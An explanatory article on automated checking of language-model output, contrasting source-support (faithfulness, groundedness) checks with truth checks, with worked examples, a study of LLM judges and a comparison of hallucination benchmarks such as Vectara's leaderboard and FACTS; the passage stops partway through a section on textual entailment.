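# Checking AI-generated claims against a supplied source or against general truth

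## What it means to check a claim against a source or against the world

Language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, do much of their work on text that people supply. A clinic might supply the transcript of a consultation and get back a note, or a lawyer might supply a set of judgments and get back an answer with citations. Some of this output is wrong, and there is too much of it for people to read closely, so researchers and companies have built automated checkers that examine it statement by statement. A checker can test whether the supplied text supports a statement or whether the statement is true. The two tests agree on many statements, which is probably why people often confuse them.

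Consider an invented source, one sentence long: "The trial enrolled 240 patients at two hospitals in Lyon." A model summarises it, and the summary contains four claims:

- The trial enrolled 240 patients.
- Lyon is in France.
- The trial enrolled 420 patients.
- The trial followed its patients for a year.

Suppose also that the trial has an entry in a public registry, and that the entry gives 240 patients and six months of follow-up.

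The figure of 240 passes both tests, and 420 fails both. "Lyon is in France" is true, but it fails a strict check against the source because the sentence doesn't place Lyon in any country. The year of follow-up fails both tests because it is false according to the registry and the source contains nothing about follow-up. If the registry had given twelve months, the claim would be true but still unsupported by the source. A strict source check therefore gives the same result for a well-known fact as for an invented detail about a clinical trial.

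The *source* is the text that a model is given and should base its output on, such as an article, a transcript, a set of retrieved passages, or the results of an agent's own tool calls. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) includes grading instructions under which the grader checks an agent's statements against what its tools returned, not against objective truth. A *claim* is one statement in the output that a reader can check on its own. A claim is *supported* when the source gives sufficient grounds for it, *contradicted* when the source implies that it is false, and *unsupported* when the source does neither, though an unsupported claim may still be true.

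The idea of "sufficient grounds" rests on *entailment*, the relation in which one text, if true, makes another true. Strict entailment allows no *outside knowledge*, meaning facts that are not in the source, so the claim about France is unsupported. Looser rules would count it as supported. Contradiction is also a looser notion than it looks. A trial that enrolled 420 patients did, literally, enroll 240 of them, but nobody reads a claim of 240 that way. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) accordingly counts a direct conflict with what the reference text asserts as a contradiction, without requiring a formal negation.

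The verdict may come from a person, a small trained classifier or, increasingly, a *judge*, which is a language model instructed to give the verdict. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes several sets of such instructions. In one of them, the judge splits the answer into sentences, labels each one, gives a short reason, and copies out the passage that supports or contradicts it. The worked example has a two-sentence source that describes apples as red fruits and bananas as yellow fruits. "Apples are red" is labelled supported, "Bananas are green" contradicted, and "Bananas are cheaper than apples" unsupported, although it is true in most shops. "Enjoy your fruit!" gets a fourth label, for sentences that need no evidence. The instructions bar the judge from using world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial", but reasonable people could disagree about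 whether a fact such as the location of Lyon is trivial.

### The grid

Three source verdicts and two truth verdicts make six combinations. The Lyon sentence can illustrate all six if we also suppose that its writer miscounted and that a third hospital in the city took part.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The trial enrolled 240 patients. | The trial ran at two hospitals. |
| Contradicted | The trial ran at three hospitals. | The trial enrolled 420 patients. |
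| Unsupported | Lyon is in France. | The trial followed its patients for a year. |

Two of these cells apply only when the source is wrong. A model that copies the source's incorrect "two hospitals" does what its user asked but repeats the error. If the model silently corrects this to "three hospitals", a source check will flag the correction.

*A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) has a smaller, two-by-two grid, illustrated with summaries of a news item about Taylor Swift. The item gives the title of her album *1989* as "1988". A summary that repeats "1988" is faithful to the source but factually wrong, while one that says "1989" is factually correct but unfaithful to the source. A third summary passes both checks by leaving the title out. The fourth fails both because it puts Swift's boyfriend, Travis Kelce, in the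 wrong football team, a detail that isn't in the item. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) has a shorter example in which the source dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct.

A supported claim can also be false because its source is out of date. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the manual for a commercial tool that checks answers against sources, gives an example in which a customer asks for the current interest rate and the chatbot answers 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The tool flags the answer and can rewrite it to "The interest rate is 4.5%", without the date. The new answer matches the source's figure, but it is true only if the rate is still 4.5% when the customer asks. The rewriting feature always changes answers to match the source, so it would make a correct answer wrong if the source had the wrong figure. Microsoft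 advises customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date, in effect acknowledging that the tool cannot do this for them.

Claims don't always fit neatly into the grid's columns, because for many of them nobody can establish what is true, or not with reasonable effort. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *HalluLens* that a test of truth needs an authority outside the model, and that such an authority can be hard to define and sometimes controversial. A truth check therefore needs a "not settled" verdict. A source check is easier in this respect because the supplied source contains all the evidence it needs.

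### Intrinsic and extrinsic

Papers in this field often use an older pair of terms, *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* hallucination. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines an intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one as output that the source can neither support nor contradict. Its example is a news text that dates the American approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019. A summary that dates the approval to 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. The text also mentions clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine but doesn't mention China, so a summary that adds that China has already started its trials contains an extrinsic hallucination.

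An extrinsic claim is missing from the source text but may still be true, since any one text leaves out most true statements. Ji and colleagues write that such output is "not always erroneous" and can even help a reader by supplying background. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a BBC article about the choice of a Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article did not give the year of the election, but a model's summary correctly put it in 2016, as did the summary written by the BBC's own journalist. The paper calls correct information that the document lacks a "factual hallucination", using "hallucination" to mean only that the information is not in the document.

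Still, missing support is a bad sign. Most of the extrinsic material that Maynez and colleagues found in the summaries of that time was wrong, and *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that claims in chat answers are less factual on average when the pages the assistant found don't support them. A source check can therefore serve as a rough proxy for truth, but it can't establish whether a particular claim is true, even when the claim is supported. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) examined the web pages behind several assistants' answers. Qwen Chat seldom drew on sources that lacked credibility, but in the answers where it did, about 60% of the factual statements rested on such sources. A source check would pass those statements whether or not they were true.

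A further drawback of the pair is that its meaning has changed. For Maynez and colleagues, "intrinsic" covered any misuse of material from the source, whether or not it contradicted the source. One summary of the London article called Sadiq Khan a former mayor, though the article names him as a likely rival candidate and does not confirm that he ever held the office. Maynez and colleagues class this error as intrinsic, but under the 2022 definitions it would more naturally be extrinsic. Bang and colleagues changed the definitions again, using "extrinsic" for output inconsistent with the model's *training data* and including in "intrinsic" additions that the input merely fails to support.

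*When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?* (Aaron Tay, 2025) gives an example that two sets of definitions classify differently. A system retrieves a passage giving the Eiffel Tower's height and year of completion, and the model adds that the tower is in Paris. The addition is extrinsic under the 2022 definitions. Under those of *HalluLens* it cannot be extrinsic, because any model's training data will place the tower in Paris, so it counts as intrinsic. Two papers' figures for "extrinsic hallucination" may therefore not measure the same thing, whereas the meanings of "contradicted" and "unsupported" have not changed.

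### Four words with two meanings

"Hallucination" is used even less consistently. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace how the term's meaning in text generation changed from translations unrelated to the original, to summaries containing material the document did not support, to anything fluent and false. They imagine a model that reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when a user asks for the address, replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. A researcher on summarisation might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher on question answering might not, because it is true.

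Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for definitions of "hallucination" and found no consistent usage. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites another audit, of 103 publications and 171 practitioners, with much the same result. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They propose reserving the word for confident incorrect answers, so that a model that says it does not know has not hallucinated. This criterion applies whether an answer is checked against a source or against the world.

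Instructions for judges also differ on whether a claim must be supported by the source or only not be shown false. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), an answer free of hallucination may contain only facts "directly supported by the input context". *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) has a prompt for one type of hallucination, factual contradiction, which requires reliable evidence that the claim is false and states that a merely unsupported claim does not count. If the source doesn't mention that Lyon is in France, a judge following the first instructions should flag that claim and a judge following the second should pass it, yet a table of results would list both as hallucination detectors.

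"Factuality" is also used in both senses. Ji and colleagues note that some authors measure it against world knowledge and others against the source, in which case it is indistinguishable from faithfulness. Jacovi and colleagues call a measure of support by a supplied document a "factuality score". *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to this score, which averages it with three others, including one for questions that the model answers from memory. Two models can have similar averages even when their strengths on document support and memory are nearly opposite. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2 on document support and 57.1 on memory, and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1 and 30.6, but their overall scores were 52.0 and 51.3.

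"Groundedness" usually refers to support from a supplied text. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* counts a claim as grounded only if the reference texts wholly entail it, and calls those texts "facts" regardless of their content. Microsoft also checks against supplied material but calls the output it flags "non-factual". *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on an early Google chatbot, instead defined groundedness as the share of responses with claims about the external world that authoritative external sources could support. *Trust but Verify*, a survey by Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025), treats a lack of "factual consistency" as a lack of verifiable support in the source text, so "factual" there refers to what the source says.

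From here on, a *source check* tests whether the source supports each claim, and a *truth check* tests whether each claim is true of the world, regardless of the source. Other writers call these a faithfulness or groundedness check and a factuality check. A *true addition* is a claim that is true but unsupported, like the one about France. A *source correction* silently replaces an error in the source with the true fact. Each use of "hallucination" will come with a note on whether it means unsupported or false. A *false alarm* is a flag on a claim that meets the chosen criterion, and a *miss* is a pass for a claim that fails it. Both depend on the criterion, so a flag on "Lyon is in France" is correct in a strict source check but a false alarm in a truth check.

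### Why anyone automates this

A careful person with the source in hand can do all of this without software, and researchers still measure the software against human judgment. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe human evaluation as slow, costly and hard to scale. People also often disagree with one another. Microsoft advertises its tool partly as a way to cut the time staff spend manually reviewing high-volume content.

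Much of the demand for checking claims against a source comes from *retrieval-augmented generation*. In this method, a system searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt, so that the model can answer from private or recent material it never saw in training. The model can still go beyond those passages. The answers in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* mixed cited evidence, search results the assistant used without citing, and the model's stored knowledge, and a reader cannot tell from the prose which is which. Tay argues that academic users prefer an answer that is faithful to its sources to one that is merely true, because they can verify the faithful one.

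Many readers have no source to check a claim against. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examined 368,644 exchanges with chat assistants and found that 31.9% of the responses invoked some authority, while 1.33% contained a web address. These figures come from saved records and do not show whether individual claims had adequate support. When an assistant summarizes a text, the original usually exists and is often one click away, but people ask for summaries to avoid reading the original.

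## Choosing which question the check should answer

Before building a checker, someone has to write down what makes an answer fail. Valjakka and colleagues give the two main options as formulas, which they wrote for question answering. In that setting *a* is a model's answer, and *R* is the reference, meaning the short correct answer (or list of acceptable ones) that a dataset holds for each question. R ⊨ c means that the reference gives sufficient evidence for a claim *c*, R ⊭ c means that it doesn't, and R ⊨ ¬c means that it contradicts *c*. With ∃ for "there is", the two criteria are:

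- Source criterion: *a* fails if ∃ c ∈ claims(*a*) such that R ⊭ c.
- Truth criterion: *a* fails if ∃ c ∈ claims(*a*) such that R ⊨ ¬c, or such that *c* is specific and false.

A specific claim gives a date, name, number, place or other detail that a person could look up. A claim counts as false if a human annotator, following a written procedure, judged it false. Both criteria apply to the whole answer, so one bad claim is enough to fail it.

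The formulas differ because R ⊭ c is a much weaker condition than R ⊨ ¬c. A short text contradicts some claims, but it leaves nearly all possible claims unsupported. One question in the study is which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference is "Melbourne". Four possible answers show how the criteria compare. The last is shortened from a model's answer in the study, and the others are invented.

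| Answer | Source criterion | Truth criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne. | Pass | Pass |
| Melbourne, founded in 1935. | Fail | Fail |
| Sydney. | Fail | Fail |
| Melbourne, the capital of the state of Victoria. | Fail | Pass |

The second answer has the right city but the wrong century, since Melbourne dates from 1835. The criteria give different results only for the fourth answer, which is correct and adds true detail.

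That pattern holds as long as the reference is right and the claims are specific. "Melbourne, which visitors tend to find dull" fails the source criterion but passes the truth criterion even if visitors love the city, because the remark is too vague to count as a specific claim. A wrong reference is a bigger problem. If the dataset had "Sydney" by mistake, the answer "Melbourne" would contradict it and fail both criteria, despite being true. This happens because the truth formula treats the reference as correct on anything it covers. To accept true answers that correct the source, a check has to drop the formula's first clause and judge every claim by outside evidence.

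### Nine hundred answers

Valjakka and colleagues wanted to know how much harm results from applying the source criterion when truth is the target. They asked because researchers who test hallucination detectors need thousands of labeled answers, and usually generate the labels by comparing each answer with the reference. Some published work counts an answer as correct if a word-overlap score exceeds 0.3, other work uses a threshold of 0.5, and one paper also used a similarity score with a threshold of 0.9. None of these rules requires evidence beyond the reference, so a true answer can score lower because it contains more than the reference does.

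The study used 300 questions from three public datasets: TriviaQA, which contains trivia; HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts; and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) each answered every question, giving 900 question-answer pairs. A human annotator labelled all 900 by the truth criterion, checking the reference first and searching elsewhere when it didn't settle a claim. The annotator failed 401 answers and passed 499. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the pairs and agreed with the first on 271.

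Seven language models then acted as judges, each with three prompts. The first, p1, uses the source criterion, so the judge must fail any claim that the reference doesn't support and must not use external knowledge. The second, p2, uses the truth criterion and includes a warning that "absent from reference" is different from "contradicted by reference". The third, p3, keeps the truth criterion and adds steps for awkward cases, such as a reference that is a refusal to answer.

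The study reports agreement with the human labels as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If p<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which two raters agree and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance, kappa is (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On Mistral's 300 answers, the annotator failed 153 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, using p1, failed 297. They agreed on 156 answers, or 52%, but two raters who failed 51% and 99% of answers at random would agree on about 51%, so kappa is only 0.02. Kappa between the two human annotators was 0.81.

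The table below gives kappa for the two strongest judges on each model's answers. The last two columns total the false alarms and misses over all 900 answers, as defined by the truth criterion. The bottom row shows a classifier trained to decide whether one text entails another, with no language model as judge.

| Judge and criterion | Llama | Gemma | Mistral | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
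| GPT-5.4, source (p1) | 0.306 | 0.240 | 0.021 | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, truth (p2) | 0.779 | 0.766 | 0.619 | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, source (p1) | 0.712 | 0.740 | 0.693 | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, truth (p2) | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.706 | 54 | 58 |
| Strict entailment classifier | 0.053 | 0.025 | 0.049 | 468 | 6 |

GPT-5.4 failed 381 of the 499 correct answers with p1 and only 76 of them with p2, but its misses rose from 4 to 47. A judge that fails everything outside the reference catches nearly every falsehood, because a false detail is very unlikely to appear in a two-word reference.

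Claude Opus 4.7's results barely changed between the prompts, but that doesn't show it was the better judge. The p1 prompt explicitly told the judges to fail unsupported claims, and GPT-5.4 appears to have done so, while Claude probably passed many true elaborations that it should have failed under p1. That would suit a team that wanted truth labels and had written the wrong prompt. A team that wanted a strict source check would have a judge applying a different criterion, and might not notice. The study has no human labels for the source criterion, so it can't establish which judge followed p1 more accurately, and Valjakka and colleagues leave the cause of the difference open.

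The p2 prompt is also longer and more structured than p1, which might have explained the improvement. To check, the researchers wrote a short version of p2 and a structured version of p1, then ran all four prompts with GPT-5-mini. Changing the criterion from source to truth cut false alarms from 266 to 60 with the short prompts and from 317 to 56 with the structured ones. Adding structure alone made little difference under the truth criterion and worsened results under the source criterion. The extra steps in p3 did not consistently help either. The improvement came from telling the judge that true information may be missing from the reference, which took one sentence in the short prompt.

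Almost all of the strict classifier's errors were false alarms. It flagged 468 of the 499 correct answers (94%), and its flags were almost uninformative, since 46% of the answers it flagged were false, compared with 45% of all the answers. Lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0.01, the best setting for these data, raised kappa only to between 0.22 and 0.40. ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, tended to miss false answers instead, with 195 misses and 63 false alarms when the researchers tuned its threshold on separate answers. An answer can share most of its words with the reference and still get an important detail wrong.

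To test whether true elaborations caused the false alarms, the researchers took the 140 answers that both annotators had passed and had a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut each one to its core by deleting words, without adding or changing any. People then checked the shortened answers and rejected two. In the remaining 138 pairs, the average length fell from 48 words to 16. GPT-5-mini, using p1, failed 73 of the full answers (52.9%) and 32 of the short ones (23.2%). Forty-five answers went from fail to pass, and four went from pass to fail. Elaboration therefore accounts for more than half of these false alarms, though the 32 that remained must have some other cause.

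These results are strong evidence about open questions with very short references, and weaker evidence about anything else. The models that answered the questions never saw the references, which served as answer keys, whereas a model writing a summary works from its source. The study therefore can't show how often a source check of summaries flags true additions. A document of several pages would also support far more of an answer than the word "Melbourne" does. All the answers were in English and came from small, fairly old models, and 258 of them were cut off by a length limit. Agreement fell as answers grew longer. Using p2, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of the shortest answers and 18–19% of the longest complete ones. The main labels come from one person, and nobody recorded how often that person had to look beyond the reference. Most importantly, many of GPT-5.4's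 381 false alarms would be correct flags by the source criterion.

### The case for checking against the source

A person with the source can quickly check whether a flag is correct. If a checker marks a line in a consultation note as unsupported, the clinician can search the transcript and see whether the patient said it. A flag from a truth check is harder to resolve, because the clinician also has to find out what evidence the checker relied on and decide whether to believe it. Source checks lose some of this advantage when readers can't or won't open the source.

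Many claims also have no authority other than the source. Suppose a patient tells a doctor they take ibuprofen twice a day. No registry records that fact, so a careful truth check could only return "not settled", and a careless one might rely on what most patients do. The same goes for what a colleague promised in a meeting or a contract that two companies signed yesterday. In such cases the source is the best available evidence, and checking a claim against it is the closest anyone can get to checking whether it is true.

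Finally, a source checker doesn't need to know the answer. The Helsinki results suggest that this can matter a lot for a small judge. When Llama-3-8B judged Mistral's answers using p1, it made 65 false alarms and 43 misses. Using p2, it made 2 false alarms and 117 misses, so it passed about three-quarters of the answers that the annotator had failed. It had handled six simple test cases for p2 without a mistake, so it could follow the rule. Valjakka and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited robustness of small models on realistic answers. The model may also have known too little, since spotting a false detail about an obscure boxer requires knowing something about the boxer. Larger judges know more, but no judge learned last week's news in training. A truth checker can search the web, but then somebody has to decide which pages count as evidence.

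This argument has a limit, since even a source checker must understand ordinary language and know some ordinary facts to read the source. How much of that knowledge it may use to draw inferences is a separate decision.

### The case for checking truth

When people act on a claim, the consequences depend on whether it is true. If an old leaflet recommends a dose that doctors now consider dangerous, an accurate summary of the leaflet is also dangerous. A source check would pass the summary, and a reader who saw that it had passed might trust the dose more.

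A source check also passes a claim that repeats a mistake in the source and flags one that corrects it. This problem matters most for assistants that answer from search results, because organizations can keep their own records accurate but not the open web.

A source check can also penalize useful context. One answer in the Helsinki study named *The Catcher in the Rye* as J. D. Salinger's most famous novel and added that it follows Holden Caulfield. The reference contained only the title, and GPT-5-mini failed the full answer under p1 but passed it after the extra material was removed. Most people who ask about the novel would probably welcome the extra detail, or at least not mind it. A developer who selects models by their scores on a source check favors models that leave such details out.

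Cheng and colleagues had to guard against an extreme version of this in their benchmark. A user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies that the company "faced challenges". That reply would get a perfect score for support because nothing in it goes beyond the report, but it would be useless. Judges therefore also decide whether a response adequately addresses the request, and one that doesn't counts as inaccurate. This penalizes responses that leave out the information the user asked for, but helpful extras can still only lower the score.

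The best argument for checking against the source is that a model that goes beyond it is relying on memory, which is sometimes wrong. Most people would gladly give up a few helpful asides in a medical note to avoid one invented symptom, though they might not make the same trade in an answer about a novel. The relative harm of losing a useful addition and accepting a false one therefore matters when choosing the criterion, as well as when setting the threshold.

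### Matching the criterion to the task

The role the text played for the model is a good place to start. When the model was given a document to work from, a claim's absence from that document is informative, so a source check suits summaries, minutes, consultation notes and answers from a company's own files. When the text is an answer key that the model never saw, a claim's absence means very little, so a truth check suits trivia, general advice and most tutoring. Valjakka and colleagues draw a similar line, limiting their criticism to open questions and accepting that support from the source is often the right target for summaries and retrieval.

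The choice of check also depends on the user's instructions. If a lawyer asks for an answer based only on three attached judgments, a true statement from a fourth judgment breaks the instruction. If a student asks for help understanding a difficult article, background from outside the article may be exactly what they want. A checker needs the user's request to tell whether adding outside information is a fault.

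Many tasks fall between the two. Cheng and colleagues say that analyzing financial reports, for example, would typically need both abilities. The revenue figure has to match the report, while a remark that the whole industry had a bad year may rest on facts from elsewhere. A single criterion will mishandle one of these claims. It is better to give separate verdicts, or at least to decide in advance which kinds of claim have to come from the report.

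### How public benchmarks choose

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, runs a widely used leaderboard based on a source check. It gives each model more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and asks for a short summary of each. The articles cover subjects such as law, medicine, finance and sport, and about half are technically demanding. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, scores each summary between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, which here means content that the article doesn't support. The published rate is the percentage of summaries that score below 0.5, so a summary with one unsupported detail counts the same as a summary with ten. Refusals don't count against the model, but the leaderboard reports separately how many articles each model summarized.

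Vectara describes hallucination as generating "factually incorrect information", but nothing in this procedure checks a fact against the world.

When Vectara launched the current version of its hallucination leaderboard in late 2025, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model and a much more capable one, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were also above 10%. Perhaps the stronger models knew more about the subjects and added more of that knowledge, or perhaps they drew more inferences. The leaderboard can't distinguish true additions from inventions, so its figures don't show which explanation is right.

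Google DeepMind took a different route and scores the two abilities separately. Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding, a test of answers based on a supplied document, in December 2024. A year later the company added three more tests to form the FACTS suite, which Cheng and colleagues describe in detail:

- Grounding (version 2) supplies a document, a request and an instruction to use only the document. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, decide whether every claim in the response has support.
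- Parametric asks 2,104 factual questions that the model must answer from memory, such as the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene. Wikipedia contains every answer, and five open models had failed every question.
- Search asks 1,884 questions that are hard to answer without looking things up, and gives every model the same search engine.
- Multimodal asks about an image, and the response has to cover the essential facts without contradicting what is known.

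Gemini 3 Pro ranked first of 15 models in the results Google DeepMind (2025) published with the suite, with an average of 68.8, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 62.1. It scored much higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Parametric (76.4 to 63.2) and Search (83.8 to 63.9), but lower on Grounding (69.0 to 74.2). The 95% confidence intervals for the two Grounding scores are about two points either way and don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly outscored Gemini 3 Pro on Grounding, with 69.9, but scored only 30.7 on Parametric. Someone who used the overall ranking to choose a model for summarizing contracts would have picked Gemini 3 Pro, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on Grounding, the part of the suite closest to that job.

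The Grounding scores depend heavily on the judges. Gemini 2.0 Flash led the original version with 83.6%, while the best score in the second version was 74.2% on the same prompts. Cheng and colleagues had replaced the judges after comparing several candidates with human ratings of 320 responses. One of the old judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, accepted nearly everything. With the original instructions, it accepted 99% of the responses that people had accepted and was poor at finding the bad ones. The new judges find more bad responses but also reject more good ones. GPT-5 with the new instructions rejected about 27% of the responses that the human raters had accepted, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected about 17%. A Grounding score of 74% therefore doesn't mean that 26% of a model's responses contained something unsupported. The scores are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often any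 of them goes beyond its source.

Newer models have since risen in the rankings. According to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest scores on Parametric (78.93%) and Search (85.56%) in late March 2026.

Vectara and Google DeepMind also treat common knowledge differently. Vectara instructs the model not to infer or use its internal knowledge, with no exception for common knowledge. However, HHEM gives each summary one overall score, so whether a harmless extra fact pushes the score below 0.5 depends on how HHEM learned to score summaries. FACTS Grounding also instructs the model to keep to the document, but its judges pass claims that "do not require grounding", and the original instructions made an exception for trivial world knowledge. In FACTS Multimodal, common knowledge is part of the evidence. A response fails if it contradicts common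 knowledge, the image or a human-written list of facts for the question, but not if it adds something true.

| Benchmark | What fails a response | A true and well-known fact that the source omits |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara's leaderboard | A low overall score for support from the article | Against the instructions, though it may not lower the score enough to count |
| FACTS Grounding | Any claim without support that needs support, or an inadequate answer | Passes if the judges think that it needs no support |
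| FACTS Multimodal | A contradiction, or too few of the essential facts | Passes |
| FACTS Parametric and Search | A mismatch with the stored answer | Doesn't arise, because there is no supplied source |

Suppose a model summarizes the earlier sentence about the trial in Lyon and calls the trial "a French trial". Taken literally, Vectara's prompt does not allow this phrase. The judges in FACTS Grounding would pass it only if they classified Lyon's location as needing no support. It would pass under the rule that FACTS Multimodal uses for images, because it contradicts nothing.

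## Deciding which inferences count as supported

Whoever builds a source check has to decide which inferences to allow. Two careful people can agree about what a source says and still disagree about whether it supports a claim. One may accept anything a reader would naturally conclude from the text, while the other accepts only what it states explicitly.

A longer version of the invented source about the trial in Lyon shows the range:

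"The trial enrolled 240 patients at two hospitals in Lyon, and 60 of them dropped out. Every patient was over 70. Half of the patients took warfarin and the other half took a placebo."

A reader could draw all seven claims below from it. The lower rows need more that isn't in the text.

| Step | Claim | What the reader has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Two hospitals in Lyon enrolled 240 patients in the trial. | Grammar |
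| Arithmetic | A quarter of the patients dropped out. | Division |
| Combining sentences | The patients at the Lyon hospitals were all over 70. | Seeing that two sentences concern the same people |
| Word meaning | Half of the patients took something with no active drug in it. | The definition of "placebo" |
| Common sense | The trial took place in France. | A fact that most adults know |
| Specialist knowledge | Half of the patients took an anticoagulant. | Some pharmacology |
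| Likely guess | Chance decided which patients took warfarin. | An assumption about how such trials usually work |

This order doesn't match how often models get each step wrong. Combining sentences needs no outside facts, yet models can do it badly. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a source that mentions a song called "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure and, separately, an album called *Hourglass* by James Taylor. GPT-4o's summary put the song on the album. By contrast, the guess in the last row would usually be right, because most trials of this design assign patients at random.

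### Strict entailment and the typical reader

Linguists have a definition of entailment that covers roughly the first four rows. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) quotes a version in which sentence A entails sentence B if B is true in every model in which A is true. A "model" here is a possible state of affairs, so a single conceivable exception defeats the inference. The Lyon trial could have let patients choose their treatment, so the claim about chance is not entailed, however likely it is.

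FraCas, a set of about 350 test questions that linguists wrote in the 1990s, includes several inferences of this kind. If APCOM sold exactly 2,500 computers and ITEL sold 3,000 more than APCOM, then ITEL sold 5,500. If the inhabitants of Cambridge voted for a Labour MP, we still don't know whether every inhabitant did.

*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) points out that the strict definition works only if each word has a fixed meaning in every context. In ordinary prose, the meanings of words vary with context. Researchers who wanted to test software on news text therefore adopted a looser standard in the Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges, public competitions that began in 2005. Each item paired a text with a hypothesis, and a program had to decide whether the hypothesis followed from the text.

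Poliak reprints parts of the instructions to the human annotators. In the first challenge, they were to accept inferences that were "very probable (but not completely certain)". In the second, a text entailed a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. In one example, a text places Shapiro's office in Century City. Annotators were to disregard the possibility that Shapiro never goes there and works elsewhere, because it was very unlikely.

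Annotators for the second and third challenges could also assume common knowledge, such as that a company has a CEO or that a country's capital is in that country. A trial in Paris would therefore count as a trial in France. Lyon isn't a capital, but the list of examples ends with "and so on", so an annotator would have had to guess whether its location counted as common knowledge too. Such guesses could be hard. In another item from the third challenge, the text called Boris Becker a former professional tennis player for Germany, the hypothesis called him a Wimbledon champion, and the official answer was that the hypothesis didn't follow. Becker did win Wimbledon, and probably more people know that than know whether presidents have to be citizens, which the instructions treated as common knowledge.

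Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected to this vagueness in a 2005 paper on whether textual inference could be "defined or circumscribed". They wanted the definition to limit how much world knowledge could enter an inference, and to separate entailment from implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without stating it. "Some of the patients recovered" suggests that others didn't, but it would still be true if all of them had. Poliak quotes their view that language software "cannot be held responsible for knowledge of what goes on in the world", though it must handle inference from text.

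Christopher Manning of Stanford replied in a 2006 manuscript, answering their title with his own, "it's hard to circumscribe, but you know it when you see it". According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, Manning opposed prescribing which inferences a context permits. He thought that annotation should feel natural to untrained people, and that software should model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. In a talk that spring, *Robust Textual Inference*, Manning (2006) described the task as drawing conclusions "as a human would", using any common sense that the text required.

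The field never formally settled the argument, but Pavlick and Kwiatkowski see a clear shift toward Manning's side. The large datasets of the following decade relied on crowd workers with light instructions and decided each label by majority vote. In an example from one of these datasets, MultiNLI, the text states that according to tax records Waters earned around $65,000 in 2000. The hypothesis is that the records "show clearly" that he earned "a lovely $65k", and the label is entailment. Nothing in the text justifies "clearly" or "lovely", and the hypothesis drops "around". An auditor would reject the inference, though most people would accept it in conversation.

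*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this approach "entailment by democracy". It accepts the approach for studying how people use language, but warns that a model could score well by imitating common reasoning mistakes.

Manning's position makes sense for software that has to understand a customer's message or a search query. But people rely on a source checker's verdicts to decide whether to trust a text. A clinician who disputes a verdict deserves a better justification than that most crowd workers would agree with it. For this purpose, Zaenen and colleagues seem closer to right. Manning's concern about untrained annotators still matters, though, because the people who label the test data will misapply a rule that only a logician can follow.

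### Readers who know different things

The typical reader is a useful standard only if readers mostly agree. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this with 500 pairs of sentences, 100 from each of five datasets. Fifty paid raters judged each pair, using a slider to mark how likely the second sentence was, given the first. After removing unreliable raters and a few unusable pairs, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

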